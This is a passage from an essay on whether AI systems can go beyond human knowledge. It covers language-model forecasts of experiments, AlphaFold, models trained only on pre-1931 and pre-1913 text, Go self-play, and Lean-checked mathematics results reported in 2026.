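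Predictions have gone better in the social sciences. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85, and it matched or beat human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was about as high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen. But *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz about the version in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4 got the size of the effects wrong by a factor of about two. It also did considerably worse on a set of 15 large studies with field experiments.

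The hindsight problem in BrainBench disappears if the model sees only what researchers wrote before they had results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast results from the plans that economists register in advance, then compared the forecasts with papers released after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. Many effects in economics are close to zero, which makes any cautious forecaster look accurate, but the model's mean squared error was also about half that of always predicting zero (0.021 versus 0.040). Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results a model can forecast so well.

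Some of the weak results reflect knowledge that models have but don't use. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of published results from drug, gene-editing and genetic studies and asked them how likely a hypothesis was. The best general models did about as well as a forecaster who always gives the average rate of true hypotheses. A model the researchers trained on this task was 2.5 times as efficient as the best general model at choosing which experiment to run next.

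Training on past outcomes has helped in AI research as well, where the task is to say which of two ideas will work better. A fine-tuned model with access to earlier papers reached 64.4 per cent when Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared it with specialists in language processing, who at 48.9 per cent did no better than a coin. It scored 63.6 per cent on ideas nobody had published. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training lifted a model with 8 billion parameters from 20 to 77 per cent on a similar task. (The starting figure is so far below 50 that the untrained model presumably often failed to give a usable answer.)

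### Protein structures and what they cost

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from measurements, and there were no expert opinions to average or combine, because no biochemist can predict the shape by looking at the sequence.

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other species. If a change at one position usually goes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn many such clues into coordinates by training on structures that laboratories had already determined. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

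Laboratories determined those training structures one at a time, often by growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* reports over 180,000 structures of proteins, nucleic acids and their complexes since the mid-1950s, all kept in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* counts about 60,000 structural biologists who have contributed. An article on the archive's European branch, *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, cites an estimate that repeating the work would cost about 19 billion dollars, or roughly 100,000 dollars per structure. The article adds that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive.

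This estimate is the closest one can get to a price for the exploration that a passive learner has used, but it is rough. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gave an older estimate of 1 to 10 billion dollars, when the archive held about 90,000 structures. Many entries are near-duplicates, such as the same protein bound to different drugs, so the network might have learned nearly as much from a shorter list. On the other hand, biologists chose most of the proteins because earlier findings had shown they were important, so much of the archive counts as exploration even in the narrow sense. The related sequences are different because they record which mutations survived over millions of years, and no person tried those mutations out.

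AlphaFold's developers got the archive for free. The AlphaFold database now holds over 214 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. That is more than a thousand times the number of structures in the archive when the database opened. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules as well, on a copy of the archive it downloaded in January 2023.

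### Individuals, the human frontier and what the record implies

A model can outperform every person who wrote its data without exceeding the best human performance. If a model learns one subject from each of 5,000 specialists, it will beat each of them in a quiz on all 5,000 subjects, even though every answer it gives came from one of them. The chess models likewise outplay the people whose games they learned from, but many other people are rated above 1500.

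AlphaFold did pass the ceiling. Nobody knew the shapes of most of those proteins before it predicted them, and laboratories have since confirmed many of the predictions. Swanson's hypothesis was also new to everyone, but a person found it. AlphaFold meets the condition set earlier for refuting the ceiling claim, so that claim is false as a general rule.

A model can outperform the people who wrote its data, but the data still has to imply the answer. One test is whether two worlds could have the same recorded words and measurements but different answers, like the two hospitals that have identical tables but should use opposite drugs. If so, no reader can tell which world it is in, however much computation it has. AlphaFold could succeed because proteins inside and outside the archive fold by the same physics. The vote of 25 works only if we can assume that people are right more often than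 wrong, because a 15 to 10 split looks the same whether the 15 are right or share a mistake.

The record usually makes an answer more likely without settling it. Swanson narrowed a vast number of possible treatments to one worth a trial by reading, but the trial was still necessary. His reading saved a lot of testing, as knowing a working dose does in the window problem.

It is hard to say how many answers the existing record implies that nobody has yet drawn from it, because a failed prediction doesn't show whether the information was missing or unused. There is some evidence for both. Wu and colleagues found that giving models more of the literature from before an advance improved their forecasts but didn't close the gap. A more direct check is to train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

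## Models with a historical cutoff as tests of discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that did this independently would be artificial general intelligence. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested a modern equivalent that uses a discovery too recent for the model to have read about.

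The test bears on the ceiling claim, the claim that going past the human frontier requires new data from acting in the world. A model whose training text ends in 1911 can't run experiments, and physicists have since confirmed general relativity, the theory it is supposed to find. AlphaFold has already refuted the ceiling claim as a general rule, but the protein shapes it predicted were the same kind of answer as the thousands in its training data. General relativity was a new theory, so a pass would refute even a narrower ceiling claim that covers only theories. It wouldn't show whether the agent advantage is merely postponed, because the test includes no active learner for comparison.

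A failure would be very weak evidence that the record was insufficient for deriving relativity, especially if the model is small. Thousands of physicists could read the record of 1911, and nearly all of them failed the test too. Suppose we put the probability that the record was sufficient at 50 per cent, and expect a small model to fail 99 per cent of the time even if it was. A failure would then lower that probability only to 49.7 per cent. Testers could add a control, such as checking whether the model can derive results that follow from its own textbooks. If it can't, its failure on relativity reflects the model and not the record.

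### A language model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest model of this kind they know of. (This is Nick Levine, not the roboticist Sergey Levine.) Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. It can't be used for the test as Hassabis stated it, since writers were discussing general relativity well before 1931. Its developers suggest testing it on later ideas instead, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

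So far they have measured how well the model predicts events. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from The New York Times and calculated how improbable the wording of each was under the model. The improbability rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but some of the rise may come from modern English rather than the events.

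Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026; not the Luo behind BrainBench) give some idea of how much wording matters in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on text up to 1913. They then took the scenes of timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, from a modern test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in older prose. With the older wording, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0.

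Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie to separate the effect of old text from the effect of size. They trained it on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. The developers suspect that badly scanned text explains part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70 per cent.

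A twin trained on modern textbooks would also be a good control in a discovery test. If it still can't explain the discovery, a model of that size had little chance of making it.

The developers tested models with the 1930 cutoff on programming in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They showed the models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each. The models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were simple one-line functions or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The prompt supplied the language and almost the whole program, so talkie had to add only the idea that subtraction undoes addition, which it could have learned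 from any arithmetic book of the period.

### Giving the model the decisive observation

Michael Hla went further with physics by training GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then trained it on more physics texts, on example answers and finally by reinforcement learning on "contradictions", which are observations that pre-1900 physics can't explain. They include radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

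Hla's model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* gives a physics score of 0.58. Hla calls this version an earlier milestone and version 11 the best. The card doesn't state the scale, so the score is only useful for comparing versions. It is probably also a little high, because Hla released the checkpoint with the highest score.

In this design, people with hindsight supply much of the discovery. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that brighter light knocks out more electrons but not faster ones, and this was one of the main clues behind Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets. A prompt that describes Lenard's result gives the model a fact missing from its training data and signals that the fact is important. The reward adds more hindsight, because whoever decides which explanations to reward knows how the puzzles were resolved. Luo and colleagues also report that GPT-1900's example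 answers came from modern language models. A success would therefore show that a small model can explain a well-chosen anomaly, but not that the record of 1900 was enough to make the discovery.

*GPT-1905* is a cleaner starting point. It is the same size and has had no training on physics puzzles. Its training data, about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the concept of the photon. Hla's model card reports no attempt at discovery.

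### Leaks from later text, and gaps in the old

A single page of a modern textbook in the training data could invalidate Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus for anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name some of Roosevelt's New Deal laws. Training for the conversational version also used judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and synthetic chats with Claude Opus 4.6, so that version is less isolated from the present than the underlying model.

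Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep later text out of their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Its example answers contain only words from the historical passages they are based on, apart from a short list of function words. Luo and colleagues then asked several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after the models' cutoffs. The table shows how often each model's conversational version gave correct information that wasn't already in the question.

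| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the models also recall little of what they were supposed to learn. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its figures would mean that about 3 per cent of later events had leaked into its corpus. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in few documents and is harder to recall, or lower, because some correct answers may be guesses. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials that had passed the filter because the catalogue dated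 them by the year the series began.

The corpora also lack much of what people knew at the time. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of TypewriterLM's text, and its collection of Royal Society papers makes up about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the text is in English, while Einstein published in German. A brilliant student who had only these texts might well fail to find general relativity too.

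### Whether the record was enough for relativity

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models couldn't have invented general relativity even with a perfect historical record. He draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Induction finds a rule in many observations, but Newton's theory of gravity already fitted almost everything anyone had measured, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Deduction derives consequences from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms.

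That leaves abduction, in which someone invents a hypothesis to explain a puzzling fact. Einstein imagined an observer falling from a roof, realised that the observer would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy thinks Einstein could do this because he was simulating a physical sensation, whereas a language model has only the words. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving models a simulated world to act in.

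Zahavy does think a modern model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have caught the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed them by two years.

A 1911 cutoff is therefore awkward for Hassabis's test, because Einstein had the idea about falling in 1907 and published it that year, so a complete record up to 1911 already contains it. A model would mostly have to do the part that Zahavy thinks models can do. A cutoff in 1905 or 1906 would test whether a model could come up with the idea.

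Zahavy's case that models can't make the jump is weaker. He says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, requires an abductive leap, so a model that solves one has made such a leap. His objection then rests on the missing sensation. But the crucial fact about falling was in print. Experimenters had shown to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity pulls. Newton's theory gives no reason for them to be equal, so a system looking for simpler explanations would have had an unexplained equality to work on. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect and that the path to it led through more complicated theories. That is a good reason to expect a long search, but not to think it impossible.

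Einstein's work on general relativity also counts against the ceiling claim. He made no new measurements while developing the theory, and the eclipse observations that supported it came years later. A defender of the claim could say that Einstein's bodily experience was data from acting in the world, but nearly every adult has similar experience, so this would imply that nearly every adult has enough data to develop the theory.

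### Counting the facts that appear once

Historical text is scarce, so models trained on it are small. A recent cutoff allows a stronger model but leaves only months or a few years of later discoveries for it to find. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent cutoff and offers a theory of how much a model could discover from a given record.

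They start from an estimate that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a record contains 1,000 statements, counting repeats, and 200 of them appear exactly once. The chance that the next statement from the same source is new is then about 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, because each of those 200 would have been new to a record of the other 999.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to explain why models make things up. A model whose probabilities match those of its source has to assign about 20 per cent of its probability to statements it has never seen, and nearly all unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must also come from that 20 per cent.

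They divide the unseen statements into two regions. Each statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. In the arbitrary region, truths are extremely rare. Let γ be the average probability of truth among the frontier statements the model produces, weighted by how often it produces each. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier is

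γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the model produces nine false statements for each true one. A chemist who needs a night to test each suggestion would wait ten nights on average for a discovery. If half of the model's new statements come from the arbitrary region, there are about 19 false ones for each true one. The formula follows directly from the definition of γ, but it shows that producing more guesses won't improve the ratio.

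The main theorems limit D, the expected probability that the model gives to discoveries on the frontier:

D ≤ β · [μ + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)]

D ≥ α(1 − ρ) · [μ − CE − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)]

Here μ is the share of training statements that appear once, and N is the number of training documents. CE, the calibration error, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's after averaging over groups of statements that the model treats alike. ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall in the arbitrary region, and δ is the permitted chance that a bound fails. Finally, m describes how rare truths are, with at least eᵐ statements in the arbitrary region for every true statement.

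For a million documents, with μ = 0.2, CE = 0.02, α = 0.05, β = 0.2, ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and m large enough to ignore, between 0.4 and 4.5 per cent of the model's statements should be discoveries. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues admit are hard to estimate in practice.

The theorems also need strong assumptions. Each document must make only one statement, and that statement must be true. Ordinary text violates both conditions. False statements must vastly outnumber true ones, and in the arbitrary region, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability of appearing. No group used to measure calibration may mix frontier statements with ones from the training data. The bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for forecasting how many discoveries a model will make.

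### Discovery experiments in materials and genomics

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials. Each question listed the elements, some required properties and the positions of the atoms in the crystal, but not which element occupied each position. The model had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot.

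Here a fact seen once meant a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. The researchers varied the share of such examples from 0 to 100 per cent but kept the total fixed at 10,000 examples in the first round of training and 4,000 in the second, which added explanations by Claude Opus 5. With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3 per cent of the test formulas when the share was 0 per cent and 27.8 per cent when it was 100 per cent.

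These results depended a good deal on the prompt. When it named only the elements, success at the highest share fell from 27.8 to 13.9 per cent. Adding half of an explanation by Claude, which had seen the answer, raised success to 56.4 per cent, and adding the whole explanation raised it to 97.3. Success with the whole explanation isn't discovery, but there is no obvious point at which a hint becomes an answer. Hints don't explain the effect of facts seen once, though, because the gain from the lowest share to the highest was about the same without the atom positions (6.7 percentage points) as with them (6.5).

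The genomics task was to find a single edit to a 200-base DNA sequence that would change its regulatory activity by given amounts in three cell types. A sequence counted as seen once if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The models trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with explanations. Both models again made more discoveries as the share increased, whether they had one attempt or 16.

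Training sets with more facts seen once are also more varied, which could explain the increase in discoveries. To test this, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements. At a share of zero, each combination appeared twice. At 40 per cent, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with the share.

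The experiments fit the theory less well on the newer materials, which are the more important test. On unseen materials from the training snapshot, discoveries and false formulas increased together, as predicted. On the newer materials, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's output was already new to it at every share, so that percentage could hardly rise. Instead, the output contained more discoveries and fewer false formulas. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that their upper bound needn't hold when the mix of elements changes, as it does in the newer materials, but real discovery often involves this kind of change.

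Discovery also stopped rising with the share of facts seen once when the model trained on the second-round data three or five times, and calibration worsened most in the sets with many such facts. Adding genomics data with many facts seen once helped slightly with materials, but only if the model also had materials data. For the free-riding argument, this suggests that a record helps discovery more when its explorers cover many different things than when they write repeatedly about the same ones.

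### Papers from before and after the cutoff

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) uses recent cutoffs to test a whole course of research. It turns 30 neuroscience papers into trees of questions, studies and results. A model proposes a question, designs a study, receives the result from the paper, and then repeats the study, asks another question or concludes. The final score, from 0 to 1, depends on the conclusions and on how much of the necessary evidence the model gathered. Among five models from 2025, GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.295, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, at 0.164.

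Of the five models, all but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended. Cui takes this as evidence that the models depend on familiar knowledge. Memory could inflate the scores on older papers, particularly because the environment accepts only proposals that resemble what the original researchers did. A model that proposes a good but different step gets hints, and the fourth hint gives the intended step.

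However, the comparison is rough because it splits only thirty papers into two groups, the newer papers may be harder, and developers don't always disclose what their models were trained on. Cui lists a cutoff of September 2025 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so presumably very few of the papers are newer than that.

InquiTree also tests something different from Hassabis's proposal, because the model receives new experimental results during the inquiry. Cui sometimes replaced these with plausible false ones. When asked whether the false results were valid in isolation, many models did about as well as chance, and during a long inquiry they sometimes did even worse. With nine false statements for every true one, these models would have needed considerable help identifying the true ones.

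## Surpassing humans by computation in games, mathematics and code

In games, formal mathematics and code, a procedure called a verifier can check answers without a human. The verifier can be the rules of a game, a proof checker or the tests for a piece of software. A system with a verifier can make its own training data. It proposes many answers, the verifier discards the ones that fail, and training makes answers like the remaining ones more likely. The improved system then proposes better answers, and the loop repeats.

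A simple game illustrates why the repetition matters. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a heap, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing a multiple of four loses against good play, because the opponent can always reply so that each pair of moves removes four stones. A program that knows only the rules can discover this by playing against itself. At first it moves at random, and the side facing eight stones still wins about 46 per cent of games, so the results give little evidence that eight is a bad position. But the program soon learns to take everything when three stones or fewer are left. From then on the side facing four always loses, so the program learns to leave four. Once it does, the side facing eight always loses too.

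A much bigger collection of random games would have contained only weak evidence about eight. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue more generally that the data must improve as the learner does, and that any fixed method of generating data will soon fall behind. Producing the games with the stones required no physical measurements.

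### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) began as a passive learner. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. Then they had it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the winner's moves. The resulting network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one that only imitated people. The full system added a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and then, in March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

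But the imitating network produced better candidate moves for the search than the stronger network did. The developers attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) was trained without any human games. It started from random play, and at each move a search improved on the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against a stronger program whose training had started from human games.

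These scores don't isolate the effect of the data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, the developers trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves, which requires predicting their bad moves too, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

This is better evidence for the agent advantage than anything from language models, since the two networks differed mainly in whether they had produced their own data. But the budgets weren't equal, because AlphaGo Zero played roughly 30 times as many games as the human collection contained. It also learned ladders, Gwern's example of what expert games leave out, only late in training. Human beginners learn them in their first lessons, and one sentence from a textbook could have spared AlphaGo Zero many games.

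### Proofs and programs

For mathematics, the usual verifier is Lean, a programming language in which proofs can be written. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with methods from the Go programs. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated 100 million more by interacting with Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the contest problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them.

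AlphaProof depended on people more than its ratio of a thousand machine proofs to one human proof suggests. Its practice problems also came from people, who had therefore already decided which questions were worth asking. The developers had a language model translate about a million of these problems into Lean, often in several versions.

AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, doesn't train its language models further, so whatever it adds to their existing abilities comes from search. The models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known result in about 75 per cent of cases and improved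 on it in about 20 per cent. A computer can quickly check an answer to most of these problems, and anyone can confirm the matrix method by multiplying it out.

### The mathematics results of 2026

AI companies tend to announce only the problems their models solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered difficult and interesting and that were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean for at most $300, without human guidance. Its computer had no network access but held algebra software, Lean and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

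Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the four other models tested solved none. Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets. A successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, so luck doesn't explain the successes. It failed in 172 attempts at the other problems.

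By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. If each group covers about one problem, the model solved or made progress on one in eleven.

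OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took far more search and more human direction. The equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This happens in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When another group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff also collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others. OpenAI doesn't separate the contribution of pretraining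 from that of reinforcement learning.

The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which contained work that brought them close to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits much of the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that reaches infinite speed, but the force it required wasn't smooth. OpenAI's system found a way to make the force smooth.

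Another OpenAI result, that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically consistent, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He sees no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that its solution is a long way off. An AI system solving it soon would be evidence against the view that these models only finish what people have nearly done.

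Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has announced two further results. In July he presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). According to the conjecture, such a map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere.

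In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that this time he described how he and Claude had divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some he admits he hasn't mastered.

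### How far the checks reach

A Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in, so people still have to confirm that it is the statement they care about. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from earlier work, an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set. An AI agent disproved the conjecture for one meaning of "density" and proved it for another, and it is still open for a third.

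The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge published no ordinary written version. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they trust the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

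The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Result | What has passed a check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | Lean proofs, against statements Epoch AI had fixed beforehand | Experts' views on how new the ideas are |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | The many results with Lean proofs | Expert reading of the others |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A Lean proof | A written proof that matches it, and the prize committee's verdict |
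| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Nothing outside the team | A data file needed for a key step |
| Yang–Mills consistency | A Lean proof, which five outside physicists accepted | Publication of the written proof |
| Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Adamczewski and Bloom count it as solved, citing Alpöge's announcement | A formal certificate or journal review |
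| Riemann hypothesis | Both the statement and the Lean proof | A version that people can read and understand |

The Jacobian result is less doubtful than its row suggests. Algebra software can check a counterexample by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so someone would probably have found a mistake since July. The claim about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force is much less secure. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody can fully check it until the missing file appears.

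*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and finds that one lemma in the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch matters for free-riding because later models will train on the paper as well as the code, and nobody has verified the paper's argument.

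### New skill without new information

Information theory appears to rule out much of what these systems do. Let X be the state of the world, Y a record of it, and Z anything that a computer produces from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In other words, processing data can't add information about the world. Yet AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play using only the rules.

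The inequality is correct, but it ignores how much work it takes to use the information. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so anyone who knows the number has, in this sense, full information about them. Most people would still have to calculate that they are 83 and 97. In the same way, the rules of Go determine perfect play, but no person or machine can work it out directly. Although self-play adds nothing to what the rules imply, it makes some of it available to a learner with limited time.

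*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the limit into account. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, it looks for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where X now stands for the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program. It measures how much structure a learner with that much time could extract. The second term at the minimum is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

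A pseudorandom number generator, for instance, can turn a 20-digit seed into a million digits. An observer with unlimited time would find only 20 digits' worth of information in them, but a learner with limited time can't predict them and has nothing to learn from them, so their epiplexity is close to zero. A file of self-play games also comes from a short program, but it has many patterns that help to predict the winner. Computation can therefore produce either good or useless training data, and the older measures of information don't distinguish between the two.

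The new measure, epiplexity, doesn't distinguish useful structure from useless structure. A million games of an invented card game might have high epiplexity, yet a model might learn nothing useful from them. However, estimates of epiplexity tracked how well models performed after training, at least on the data tested.

The mathematician Frank Calegari used a related image to defend Alpöge, whom others had criticised for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. He argued that Alpöge had found the book with the proof in a library of every possible book and taken it off the shelf. The proof had always followed from the axioms, but the library has far too many books to search at random. Pretraining made some books more likely to be tried, and Lean could check whether the proof in a book was correct.

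### Whether a proof checker is part of the world

Astra's Erdős solutions come very close to refuting the ceiling claim in the way described at the start. The record was frozen, the computer had no network connection, nobody had solved the problems before, and a later check confirmed the answers. But Astra could run Lean and read its error messages. If that counts as getting new data by acting in the world, the solutions don't refute the claim.

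Silver and Sutton would probably say it counts. They describe AlphaProof's exchanges with Lean as experience of an environment, and cite AlphaProof to support their view that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Gwern sees many layers between an algorithm and its environment rather than a hard boundary, and his broad definition of actions would include running Lean.

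On this reading, the ceiling claim is hard to dispute but not very informative. A mathematician with a pencil also acts on the world and learns from what she has written, so the claim means only that nobody makes discoveries without working on them. It is no reason to think that an AI system needs a laboratory or a robot.

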